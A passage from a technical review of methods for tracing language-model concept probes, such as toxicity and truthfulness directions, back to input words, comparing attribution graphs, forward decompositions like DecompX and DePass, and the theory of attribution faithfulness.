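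Transcoder errors can hide which input words activated a concept. In one test, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with erratic capitals and misspellings, and Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features linked to refusal. Nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words. Transcoders are least reliable on unusual text like this, which is also where a safety team may most want an explanation.

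Freezing attention leaves the same gap here as in relevance propagation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt".

The graph also shows only active features. If the reporting frame lowers the toxicity score by switching off a feature that a bare "You are an idiot." would activate, that feature won't appear in the note's graph. Comparing this graph with one for the bare insult could reveal it.

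The connections also need testing, because a transcoder can reproduce a block's output by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model and found that the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. The effects of a change in the original model and in the frozen replacement had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over more layers. A link from the first layer to a probe at layer 22 is therefore less trustworthy than one between neighbouring layers.

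### A graph with the probe at its root

Palit and colleagues call their version Concept-Targeted Attribution. They use cross-layer transcoders and the same construction, with the concept score S as the target. They tested it on four concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with a difference of means as the direction for each:

- Toxicity compares toxic sentences with non-toxic paraphrases.
- Sentiment compares positive with negative film reviews.
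- Reasoning compares questions that combine several facts with questions that need only one.
- Truthfulness compares true with false statements about cities, translations and other facts.

They choose the layer where the average score of texts with the concept rises most steeply, provided that accuracy there is close to its peak. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because at the most accurate layer the residual stream may only be carrying forward something the model computed much earlier. In Gemma, this method gave layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness, with accuracies between 80% and 90%.

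The reasoning is sensible, but the rule ignores texts without the concept, so it would also count a rise that occurs in texts both with and without it. Activations often grow longer with depth, which could produce such a rise. It would be safer to use the gap between the two groups, relative to the spread within each.

They then built two graphs for each of 50 prompts per concept, one with the concept score as its target and one with the logit of the next token. They removed one of three sets of features: those found only in the concept graph, only in the logit graph, or in both. The table gives Gemma's average concept score and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which its top next token changed.

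| Concept | Before | Concept-only features removed | Logit-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity, removing about 190 concept-only features lowered the probe's score by 60% and never changed the next token. Removing about 347 logit-only features changed the token every time but hardly affected the score. A graph for the next token would have missed many of the features that contributed to the toxicity score, which is a good reason to start from the probe.

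The result for truthfulness is less clear, because removing its concept-only features reduced the score by only 29% and changed the token on a quarter of the prompts, while removing the shared features reduced it by 93%. The reasoning result is hard to interpret because the score was negative on all the test prompts, including those that should have had the concept. The graph for those prompts shows why the activation pointed away from "reasoning".

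### Are knowing and saying separate?

Palit and colleagues conclude that a model uses distinct, causally separable circuits to represent a concept and to produce its output. Their ablations support the weaker claim that one can often remove much of a concept score without changing the next token.

The shared features are the most direct evidence against a clean separation. For every concept except sentiment, removing them changed the score more than removing the concept-only features. For toxicity, about 166 shared features accounted for 66 points, compared with 61 for the larger concept-only set, so much of what the model uses to detect toxicity also affects the text it generates next.

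Some of the contrast also follows from how the experiment selects features. A feature counts as concept-only if its influence on the logit is too weak to survive pruning. Removing such features leaves the token unchanged, which is a useful check on the graphs. But we should expect a similar result for any two targets, even ones the model computes largely in the same way, because a feature just below the cut-off in one graph counts as absent from it.

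The probe's position has a similar effect, because features above its layer can change the next token but not the score. For truthfulness in Llama, the probe sits at layer 1 of 16, so most of the roughly 359 logit-only features probably lie above it and could not have affected the score.

The researchers did not run a control that removed the same number of active features at random. Removing 300 to 500 features might change the next token regardless of what those features do. A single token is also a narrow test of "saying", because removing toxicity features could make "removed" less likely but still the top choice, or change the reply a sentence later.

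The Llama results are weaker still. The truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate, and removing its roughly 11 concept-only features had almost no effect on the score. For toxicity, removing the shared features raised the score from 0.43 to 0.67. For sentiment, removing the concept-only features moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. This changed its sign and made its magnitude about five times as large, although the paper describes the change as a reduction in magnitude.

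Palit and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs miss anything the transcoder omits or merges, that a probe may respond to style, and that the work needs to cover more architectures and use finer interventions. The first limit means the true overlap between representing a concept and writing the next word could be larger than the graphs show, because any computation in the error nodes belongs to neither set of features.

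### What the features show about the probes

The graphs are more convincing as evidence of what a probe responds to. For each concept, Palit and colleagues recorded which features appeared in the graphs of 100 prompts, then trained a linear model to predict the probe's score from which features were present.

Two features in the first layer largely determined the predicted toxicity score. One responds to insults about mental capacity, and the other to expletives and slurs. Each appeared in about half of the prompts, and either one shifted the predicted score by more than 17 points when present. The insult feature should detect "idiot" in the moderator's note.

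This counts against the same paper's claim that training on paired sentences forces the probe to detect an intent to harm instead of keywords. A toxic sentence and its polite paraphrase share a topic but usually differ in the offensive words, so a detector of offensive words could separate them very well. It would also react strongly to a quoted insult. A feature in layer 5 that responds to harmful context adds to the score on some prompts, so the probe probably detects more than offensive words.

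The sentiment probe is a better example of how a heatmap could mislead. Its most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 graphs and was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews. Palit and colleagues infer that it marks the text as a film review, not as a favourable one. A heatmap that traced the score through this feature would highlight words typical of reviews, which a reader might mistake for evidence of praise.

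The probe still detects sentiment, with 80.1% accuracy. But a feature that adds the same amount to positive and negative reviews raises the score without helping to separate them. Subtracting the attributions for a matched negative review would remove most of that feature's contribution, which is another reason to choose a contrast before tracing. The presence of features explained at most 23% of the variance in the sentiment score, and only 8% at layer 21. Sentiment seems to depend on how strongly features are active and how they combine, which a list of the features present doesn't capture.

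In the reasoning graphs, one feature appeared on 71 reasoning prompts and on none of the factual-recall prompts. It responds to choices such as "formal or casual", so it marks a type of question. In the truthfulness graphs, one of the main features responds to place names, which are common in a dataset that includes statements about cities. Ordinary probe control tasks would not expose either correlate.

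The feature labels also need checking, because a person chooses them after looking at examples. A trace can therefore have correct edges but wrong labels. The feature that marks film reviews in the sentiment graphs also marks expletives and slurs in the toxicity graphs. It may respond to a wider category, such as strongly evaluative language, or to several unrelated things. The paper also describes one truthfulness feature as a detector of news-style factual claims in one place and of city names in another. One could test the interpretation of the sentiment feature by removing it and measuring whether the probe still separates good reviews from bad ones.

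### Two steps with a single dictionary

Full graphs need a transcoder for every layer below the probe. A simpler approach uses one sparse autoencoder at the probe's layer. The concept score then splits exactly into

S = v · b + Σₖ hₖ (v · dₖ) + v · error

where the error is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. One picks the features with the largest terms and traces each back to the tokens separately. If a feature for insults supplies 8 points of the score and one for complaints supplies 5, the first might trace to "idiot" and the second to "harassment report". A single heatmap would have merged the two.

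Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, take this two-step route in a ModernBERT classifier for Alzheimer's disease. They first score each sparse feature's importance for the diagnosis, ψₖ, and then apply the chain rule:

Φⱼ = Σₖ ψₖ · ∂hₖ/∂xⱼ

Here xⱼ is one number in the input embeddings. Because the second step uses a derivative, it measures sensitivity to xⱼ rather than xⱼ's contribution. Other attribution methods can replace the derivative, and Mamalakis and colleagues apply six of them, including integrated gradients.

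Their results provide little evidence about whether the traces are correct. They measured how concentrated the attributions were and how much they changed when the input changed slightly, but an explanation that never changed at all would be perfectly stable and still useless. Sparse features alone made almost no difference to stability. For patients, the instability of gradient × activation was 5.61 without them and 5.63 with them. The large improvement, from 5.05 to 1.62, came when they combined sparse features with a separate network that rewrites the attributions. They trained that network on an objective that includes the same stability and concentration measures, so its good scores are partly a result of the training.

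For a concept score, the first step is exact, but the accuracy of the second depends on the method used. Relevance propagation is a reasonable choice, starting from eₖ · x, the feature's value before its bias and threshold. However, the approach provides names for only the last stage before the probe, not for anything between the tokens and that stage.

### A model trained to have concepts

In all these methods, researchers fit the features to a model after its training. The company Guide Labs instead trained a model with named concepts built in. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, which writes by filling in masked tokens. An automated system labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Between the last layer and the output matrix, a concept module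 rewrites the final activation as

x = Σᵢ pᵢ Kᵢ + Σⱼ qⱼ Uⱼ + r

where pᵢ is the activation of a labelled concept and Kᵢ its learned direction, qⱼ and Uⱼ are the same for concepts that the model found without labels, and r is the remainder. A logit is the dot product of x with a token's output vector w, so labelled concept i contributes exactly pᵢ (Kᵢ · w) to it.

The terms add up exactly because r is whatever the concepts leave over. They would add up even if the concepts were meaningless. A more informative result is that labelled and unlabelled concepts together supplied 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, with r supplying the rest, though there are three times as many unlabelled concepts as labelled ones. A language model rated how well the labelled concepts' directions matched their names, and gave an average of 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5.

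The step from concepts to input words is not exact. Below the concept module, Steerling is still a transformer with attention and MLP blocks, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. They attribute outputs to input tokens using integrated gradients, with the mask token's embedding as the baseline, so each token's share depends on the path from that baseline to the input. They apply the method to an output logit, so it identifies the words that affected the output, not the words that activated a concept. One could apply it to a concept instead, preferably to its value before the sigmoid that produces pᵢ.

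Steerling has a better baseline than most models. It constantly saw text with masked tokens during training, so a mask really means "no information here". But training used only complete tokens and complete masks, never an embedding between the two, so Madsen and colleagues go too far when they say that the whole path from mask to token consists of states the model was trained on. Replacing "idiot" with a mask and running the model again avoids those intermediate embeddings and gives a cleaner deletion test than an ordinary model allows.

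The concept activations also need careful reading. The labels cover passages of about 150 tokens or more and don't mark which words express the concept. For a passage, the model predicts a concept's presence as

1 − Πₜ (1 − pₜ)

where pₜ is the concept's activation at masked token t. One high activation anywhere in the passage is enough to satisfy this part of the training, so its position is weak evidence about which words express the concept.

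The product includes only masked tokens, so this training teaches the module to predict the concepts of text the model has yet to fill in, rather than to recognise concepts in the prompt. When Steerling continues the moderator's note with "removed", its toxicity concept could therefore stay low even if earlier layers had represented the insult. Testing whether they had would require a probe in those layers and a trace back from it, as in any other transformer.

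## Starting from the inputs instead

Relevance propagation, LTP and attribution graphs all start at the probe and work down to the words. A forward decomposition starts with the words and carries each token's contribution up separately. Write xᵢ←ₖ for the part of the activation at position i that belongs to input token k. The parts add up to the whole activation:

xᵢ = Σₖ xᵢ←ₖ

Before the first layer, the part of position i's vector that belongs to token i is that token's whole embedding, and the other parts are zero. Each layer computes new parts from the ones it receives. At the probe, v · xᵢ←ₖ is token k's contribution to the concept score.

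Attention with frozen weights preserves the sum, because it only multiplies the parts by fixed matrices and adds them up. The MLP blocks are harder to handle, and the earliest methods left them out. Those methods also tracked a single number per token instead of a vector.

### From shares to vectors

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout. It averages each layer's attention weights over the heads to get a matrix W, and mixes W equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection:

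A = ½W + ½I

Multiplying these matrices from the first layer to the last gives each token's share of each position. Suppose "platform" gives "idiot" a weight of 0.6 and itself 0.4 in every layer. Each layer then passes on 0.3 from "idiot" and 0.7 from "platform". After two layers, "platform" accounts for 0.7² = 0.49 of its own position and "idiot" for the other 0.51.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that they trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and compared the effects with the scores from raw attention weights and from rollout. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. For a DistilBERT model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

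Rollout is biased towards early tokens in models that generate text. Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so shares can only move towards earlier tokens. In the example above, "idiot" has 97% of the position after ten layers, although the attention pattern never changed. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues found in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) that uncorrected rollout ranked the tokens of factual statements worse than chance in Llama-3.1-8B.

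The equal weighting of attention and the residual connection is also arbitrary. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured how much of an attention block's output came from other positions and found that it was considerably less than half. Rollout also has no target. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that it estimates the same contributions whichever class an image classifier favours, so it would produce the same map for toxicity and politeness in the moderator's note. Rollout can still describe how attention connects positions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses it this way, but cautions that it does not describe how the activations themselves evolve.

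*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduces ALTI, which replaces the attention weights with a better estimate of how much each position contributes to the attention block's output. ALTI computes the vector that each position adds to that output, including the residual connection, and scores how close the vector is to the whole output. It then multiplies the layers' matrices together, as rollout does. Information flow routes later used the same proximity score.

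ALTI-Logit (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023, *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*) extends ALTI to a specific target, the logit of a predicted word. It first computes how much each attention block raises that logit by reading from each position, then uses ALTI to divide that amount among the input tokens. In the paper's illustration, a block raises the logit of "time" by 10 through one position and by 4 through another. The word "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, so it receives 5 + 1 = 6. Replacing the predicted word's output vector with v would divide a concept score among the input tokens in the same way.

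In grammar tests, ALTI-Logit matched the linguistic evidence more closely than gradients did. However, it counts what each MLP block adds to the logit without dividing that amount among the input tokens. If an MLP block in layer 15 supplied most of a toxicity score, most of the score would not be traced to the input.

The shares also lose information. Suppose the activation at some position is (2, 2), of which (2, 0) comes from "idiot" and (0, 2) from "report". Each word has a share of one half. If a later head reads only the first entry and adds 2 to the toxicity score, the whole 2 is due to "idiot", but a method that uses only the shares assigns 1 to each word.

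### Carrying the whole vector

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by keeping the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) separate through every layer. It freezes the attention weights and the normalisation divisors. For an MLP neuron with input z and output g(z), it freezes the ratio g(z)/z and multiplies each token's part of z by that ratio. If z is 4, with 3 from "idiot" and 1 from "report", "idiot" gets three quarters of the output. Relevance propagation uses the same rule for activation functions, but applies it in the opposite direction.

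DecompX also divides each bias among the tokens, although biases don't come from any token. Token k's share of a bias b is proportional to |b · zₖ|, where zₖ is now the token's part of the vector to which the model adds b. Dividing the biases makes the tokens' contributions add up to the model's output, but Modarressi and colleagues found that it had little effect on the ranking of tokens.

The DecompX paper tested its method on BERT classifiers by masking the tokens ranked most important and measuring the average fall in the predicted class's probability. On HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, the fall was 0.612 for DecompX, 0.469 for ALTI and 0.445 for integrated gradients. Carrying vectors beat multiplying shares even with the MLP blocks and biases left out. Leaving out the classifier's final layers and ranking tokens by vector length instead hurt the results more than leaving out the MLP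 blocks did. Those final layers serve as the concept direction here, so a forward decomposition needs a good target as much as a backward one does.

DePass, short for decomposed forward pass, extends the approach to models that generate text. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, also freeze attention and normalisation, but they divide each MLP neuron's output differently. If aₖ is the dot product of token k's part with the neuron's input weights, token k gets the share

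exp(aₖ) / Σₘ exp(aₘ)

This is the softmax function again, now applied to tokens' parts. Consider a neuron that adds 10 to the concept score, with dot products of 2 for "idiot", 0 for "harassment" and −1 for "the". The softmax gives them 8.44, 1.14 and 0.42. DecompX's rule gives them 20, 0 and −10, because the dot products sum to only 1. The softmax avoids these extremes, but it gives positive credit to "harassment", which had no effect on the neuron, and to "the", which pushed it down.

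Hong and colleagues call the softmax rule a heuristic and justify it by its results. On factual statements in Llama-2-7B, removing the top 10% of tokens changed the answer's probability by 80.8% with softmax shares and by 59.4% with a linear rule. The published formula is for an MLP block without a gate, so it doesn't specify how to divide credit for the product of two factors in a Llama model.

| Method | What it carries up | Attention | Normalisation | MLP blocks |
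|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | One share per token | Average weights, mixed equally with the residual connection | No treatment | No treatment |
| ALTI-Logit | One share per token | Frozen weights, with the vectors each position adds | Frozen divisor | Adds their effect on the target but doesn't trace it to tokens |
| DecompX | One vector per token | Frozen weights | Frozen divisor | Frozen ratio of output to input |
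| DePass | One vector per token or other part | Frozen weights | Frozen divisor | Softmax shares of each neuron's output |

The softmax also makes the attributions depend on how one divides the text. In the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the tokenizer splits the name into five tokens. When Hong and colleagues treated these as five parts, the attributions summed to 1.30 for "Danielle" and 6.05 for "Darrieux". When they treated each word as one part, the attributions were 1.85 and 4.12. The total over the whole prompt was about 22.2 both times. With a linear rule, a word's contribution always equals the sum of its pieces' contributions.

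### Reading a probe at any layer

A forward decomposition keeps a full vector for each token at every layer and position it reaches, so a probe can read the parts wherever it reads the activation:

v · xᵢ = Σₖ v · xᵢ←ₖ

A single upward pass can therefore show where "idiot" starts to contribute to toxicity, or how its contributions at "platform" and at the closing quotation mark differ. The same pass can also show its contributions to sentiment or truthfulness.

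Hong and colleagues used this on truthfulness probes. They gave models a question together with a false statement, which made most of them far less accurate. An earlier method, TACS, masks the tokens at which the probe detects untruthfulness. Hong and colleagues instead traced the probe's score at those tokens and masked the same number of tokens, choosing the ones that had contributed most to the score. On CounterFact, a set of factual statements, Llama-3.1-8B was 60.6% accurate without the false statement and 3.3% with it. TACS raised the lower figure to 16.0%, and DePass raised it to 59.2%.

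DePass did better than TACS in 10 of 12 comparisons. The exceptions were the two Qwen2 models smaller than 10 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, where TACS led by 8.2 and 3.6 percentage points. This is good evidence for tracing a probe to its sources instead of masking the tokens where it is most active, but not for tracing upwards, because the comparison included no backward method. The comparison also measured answer accuracy, not how far masking lowered the probe's score.

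The readout can also be a sparse feature. In one example, a feature for climate change in layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B had an activation of 7.47 at the word "environmental". DePass attributed 9.44 to "climate", 21 tokens earlier, and −0.66 to "environmental" itself. Someone who looked only at where the feature was active would have picked the wrong word as the source.

### Why both orders give the same answer

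Freezing attention weights, divisors and activation ratios makes the network below the probe linear. Leaving biases aside, it is then one large matrix J. It takes the embeddings of all the tokens, stacked into a single long vector x, and gives the activation at the probe. The upward order computes Jx and takes its dot product with v. The downward order computes Jᵀv, which is the effective target at the bottom, and takes its dot product with x. Written out in full, both are the same sum:

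(Jx) · v = Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢ Jᵢⱼ xⱼ = x · (Jᵀv)

For an example small enough to do by hand, let each token have a single number, 1 for "report" and 3 for "idiot", so x = (1, 3). Let v = (1, −1) and

J = [[1, 2], [0, 1]]

Going up gives Jx = (1·1 + 2·3, 0·1 + 1·3) = (7, 3), whose dot product with v is 7 − 3 = 4. Going down gives Jᵀv = (1·1 + 0·(−1), 2·1 + 1·(−1)) = (1, 1), whose dot product with x is 1 + 3 = 4.

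The individual attributions also agree. Going up, the part for "report" starts as (1, 0) and stays (1, 0), which contributes 1. The part for "idiot" starts as (0, 3) and becomes (6, 3), which contributes 3. Going down, the effective target gives "report" 1·1 = 1 and "idiot" 3·1 = 3.

A real network has many layers, so J is a product Jₙ…J₂J₁. Its transpose is J₁ᵀJ₂ᵀ…Jₙᵀ, which a backward pass applies to v one layer at a time. So the two orders agree at any depth, provided both freeze the same quantities and treat biases the same way.

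Some methods with different names are therefore the same method. Without its rule for biases, DecompX freezes the same quantities as relevance propagation with frozen attention, so the two must give every token the same number, apart from rounding, when applied to the same network and target. If a benchmark ranks one above the other, there is a mistake in the code. Running both on a short text is a good way to check an implementation.

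Jantsch and colleagues give the nearest published statement of the result, motivating LTP by presenting an upward form of the attribution alongside a downward one. They write the downward form with an inverse, f⁻¹, and call their operations inverse transformations. An inverse would give the wrong answer. In the example above, J⁻¹v is (3, −1), and its dot product with x is 0 instead of 4. LTP's formulas use transposed matrices, so the error is only in the notation and doesn't affect the method.

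Given this equivalence, LTP's lead over DePass in most faithfulness tests reflects their different rules for assigning credit, not the direction in which they trace it. LTP sends part of the credit through queries, keys and gates, while DePass freezes the attention weights and uses softmax shares.

One could run LTP's rules upwards from the inputs and get the same attributions. Hong and colleagues say that an additive treatment of queries and keys would make the number of terms grow quadratically, since every token's part of the query can combine with every token's part of the key. An upward pass could avoid these pairs as LTP does, by splitting the query while keeping the key whole, then splitting the key while keeping the query whole, and giving each split half of the credit.

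### What the order does change

The two methods differ most in how much computation they need. A single backward pass gives the contributions of all the inputs to one concept score. Another concept, or the same concept at another position or layer, usually needs another backward pass. A forward decomposition gives the contributions to every concept at every layer, but it must carry each input part separately.

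Carrying 15 parts up through the layers takes much less computation than a thousand backward passes when tracing a thousand concept directions in a 15-token note, but a backward pass takes far less when tracing one concept in a 3,000-token document. At each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a full set of parts for that document would have about 10 billion entries, compared with 7 million for the ordinary activations. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that memory limits force them to process parts in groups. On long texts, DePass took over 40 times as long as LTP.

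Asking a simpler question often reduces the computation needed. For example, two parts are enough to find out whether the quotation raised the toxicity score, one for the quotation and one for everything else. The parts can also be model components instead of words. In a middle layer of Llama-2-7B, DePass scored all 11,008 MLP neurons in 7.2 seconds, while ablating them one at a time took 321 seconds.

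Pruning can make the downward and upward searches give different results. A downward search can discard whatever contributes little to the concept. If the concept hasn't been specified yet, an upward search has to use some other criterion, such as the length of each part. It might then discard a short vector from "idiot" that points exactly along the direction a later head reads. The two searches can therefore end with different words even if they freeze the same quantities at the same values.

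The order also limits the choice of rules for nonlinear steps. DePass has every token's part at a neuron, so it can compare them before dividing the output. A backward pass has only the total activation and the effective target at that point, so it cannot reproduce the softmax rule. But unlike an upward pass, it has information about which outputs matter to the concept, so it could treat those that raise the score differently from those that lower it.

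The last practical difference is when one has to choose the concept. A backward pass needs v at the start, but after an upward pass one can compare the stored parts with a direction chosen later.

For a linear method, one can also combine the two by carrying the parts up and the effective target down until they meet. At any layer in between,

tᵢ · xᵢ←ₖ

is the amount of token k's contribution that passes through position i, and adding it up over all positions gives token k's attribution. If "idiot" contributes 8 points to the toxicity score, this might show that 6 of them pass through the closing quotation mark at layer 10. Neither pass alone gives this number. The upward pass doesn't know what the later layers will do with the part, and the downward pass doesn't know which token it came from.

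### Where should an explanation start?

The equivalence resolves an arithmetic question. Researchers also disagree about whether to start from human concepts or from the network's components, and a matrix identity can't resolve that disagreement.

One reason to start with concepts is that people's questions are usually about them. A moderator wants to know why the model represented a note as toxic, and a complete list of active neurons wouldn't explain that. Zou and colleagues' work on representation engineering therefore uses representations as its basic unit. Starting with concepts may also be the only practical option in large models, where finding neuron-level explanations could take too much computation.

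Mechanistic researchers reply that choosing a concept in advance can impose a human theory on the model. They prefer to take the network apart, study its smallest components and how they interact, and build abstractions from what they find. Researchers working this way could discover something that nobody would have thought to probe for.

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) criticise both sides for overconfidence. Work that starts from concepts can mislead when nobody tests its assumptions, because different mechanisms can produce the same observation. Work that starts from components also makes assumptions, though they are less visible. Researchers have to decide which components to examine, which inputs to use, which changes to measure and how to describe the results. They also tend to begin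 with small networks and simple tasks, and their methods may not work on the capabilities that matter.

Vilas and colleagues take their main evidence from the history of neuroscience. Some researchers hoped that a complete map of the brain's connections would reveal how the brain produces thought. Vilas and colleagues quote the verdict that such projects "overpromised and underdelivered". The same circuit can take part in several functions, and the same function can involve several circuits, so the map alone didn't explain what the circuits did. Researchers had long known which brain areas were involved in speech, but they understood each area's role better only after proposing the steps that speech processing requires.

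The comparison with neuroscience is limited because researchers can record every activation of a language model and rerun it with any change they like, which nobody can do with a brain. But neuroscientists also had trouble knowing what to look for, and better access to a model's components doesn't by itself solve that problem.

Vilas and colleagues conclude that researchers need both approaches at once, with the findings of each constraining the other. For example, a theory of how a model recognises quoted abuse suggests what to look for in its layers, and what researchers find there may show that the theory is wrong.

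### Testing the two objections

A serious objection to tracing from a probe is that the model may not use the chosen concept. The mathematics works for any vector, so even a random direction has a score, and a method that conserves relevance will divide all of that score among the words. Complete attributions are therefore no evidence that the model uses the concept. Vilas and colleagues recommend asking how likely a method would be to reveal that a supposed mechanism was absent. A trace alone would never reveal this, so researchers need a separate experiment, such as removing the direction and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

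How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the trace. If a deployed probe has raised an alarm, its operators need to know which words caused it, whether or not the model uses the direction. The objection applies when someone claims that the trace explains how the model understands toxicity.

Tracing upwards from the inputs only postpones the choice of direction. A forward decomposition yields a vector for each token at each position, and someone must still choose a direction to read those vectors with.

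The opposite objection is that a search upward from the inputs may never reach a useful abstraction. For the moderator's note, one could list every neuron's contributions and still not know whether the model had detected the quotation marks. Sparse features partly address this because training finds them without anyone naming a concept first, but some are hard to interpret.

As Vilas and colleagues recommend, the toxicity graphs of Palit and colleagues combine a concept that came from people with features found by a search that didn't use the concept. The probe picked out the relevant features from a very large dictionary, and those features showed that the probe relied on offensive words.

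### Refinement and abstraction

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give a formal account of what it means to move between a coarse description of a model and a detailed one. They separate a model's syntax, a diagram of its parts and the connections between them, from its semantics, the functions that the parts compute. A syntactic refinement R replaces the diagram with another one, usually by opening up a part into smaller parts, while keeping the functions the same:

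⟦f⟧ = ⟦R(f)⟧′

Here f is a part of the old diagram, R(f) is its replacement, and the double brackets stand for the function each one computes. Researchers can relax the equality to allow a stated amount of error, and would have to for most sparse features.

A refinement is compressive if the new diagram takes no more bits to describe than the old one, counting the connections as well as the parts. Suppose a block multiplies its input by a 100 × 100 matrix with 8 bits per number, which takes 80,000 bits. If the matrix is the product of a 100 × 5 matrix and a 5 × 100 matrix, those two take only 8,000 bits. Describing the extra connection might take another 100, so the refinement saves 71,900 bits. It also shows that the block's output depends on its input only through five numbers.

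People may still be unable to interpret those five numbers, so Gauderis and colleagues add a parsimony criterion. Under this criterion, a compressive refinement gives a more concise explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as interpreting the parts adds. In the example, explaining the five numbers can take at most 71,900 more bits than explaining the original block.

The weakest point of the account is that nobody knows how to measure human understanding in bits. Gauderis and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people find easier to interpret, so that every compressive refinement satisfies the criterion. But finding such a code requires knowing what people find easy to interpret, which was the original problem. They rely on the conjecture that people can understand most of the regularities a capable model uses. The paper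 is theoretical and includes no test on a trained model.

The account is useful for the dispute because it treats the two directions as counterparts. Abstraction reverses refinement by collecting small parts back into larger ones, and one can refine some parts of a diagram and abstract others without losing the connection to the original model. For the moderator's note, this would mean refining the few blocks that carry most of the toxicity score and leaving the rest as single boxes. A concept trace can identify those blocks.

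Gauderis and colleagues favour searching from the components up. They argue that testing a high-level explanation against a network requires already having one. They also cite a result that any high-level explanation can be matched to any network if concepts aren't assumed to be linear. A concept direction is linear by definition, which rules out the most arbitrary matches, but a linear probe can still detect a correlate of the concept.

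They also criticize attribution, which they say explains individual predictions through surface-level heuristics and gives little insight into mechanisms. This criticism is fair for a heatmap over the input words, but less so for a trace that follows the concept through named features or shows which positions carried it, since those steps are claims about the mechanism that patching can test.

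## How faithful the methods are and what they cost

An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model's computation depends on. Even for detectors small enough to work out by hand, this standard allows several different answers. Patching can show that a trace is wrong, but which result counts against it depends on the question the trace is meant to answer.

### Two toy detectors

Suppose the concept score is S = g · u, where g = 2 is a gate and u = 3 is another factor. The score is then 6, and setting either factor to zero reduces it to zero.

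Suppose instead that two insults with strengths a and b add to the score up to a ceiling of 1, so S = min(a + b, 1), with a = b = 1. Removing either insult alone doesn't change S, because the other is enough to reach the ceiling, but removing both lowers S by 1.

| Method | g and u in the product | a and b under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one input | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient × input | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
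| Relevance propagation with the half rule | 3 and 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 3 and 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The gradient is zero at a + b = 2 because S has already leveled off. Along the line from zero to the input, the sum reaches 1 halfway, so each input has a gradient of 1 for the first half and 0 for the rest, which averages to 0.5. Relevance propagation also gives 0.5 each because it holds the ratio of output to input fixed at 1/2.

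Each of these numbers is the correct answer to some question. If a moderator wants to know how much the score would fall without u, the answer is 6, and an attribution of 3 is misleading. If the aim is to divide a score of 6 between two inputs, 3 each is reasonable and 6 each is impossible. Under the ceiling, deleting a word with an attribution of 0.5 doesn't stop the alarm, but an attribution of 0 for both words would suggest that neither contributed to it.

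*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions, which give one number per input, fail even on some very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It attributes to groups of inputs instead. This works for the ceiling example, where removing a and b together gives the missing 1. A 15-token note has only 105 pairs, so one can test them all, but the number of larger groups soon becomes unmanageable.

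### What a correct total leaves open

Integrated gradients gives scores that add up to a meaningful total. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved how little follows from this. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the text and its average output on the baseline:

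Σⱼ Φⱼ = S(x) − average of S over the baseline

An attribution method is linear if, whenever S is a sum of functions that each depend on one input, every input gets the attribution it would get if S were that input's function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

The theorem concerns questions about how S responds to a small change in one input, such as whether S rises or falls, or whether it changes at all. For any two possible answers, someone who sees only the attributions can't be sure of doing better than random guessing.

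A case with one input, the strength of an insult from 0 to 1, shows why. In detector A, the score rises steadily from 90 to 102. In detector B, it rises from 90 to 106 at half strength, then falls to 102. Completeness requires an attribution of 12 in both cases, but a slightly stronger insult would raise the score in A and lower it in B. If S is a sum of such one-input functions, linearity extends the problem to every input.

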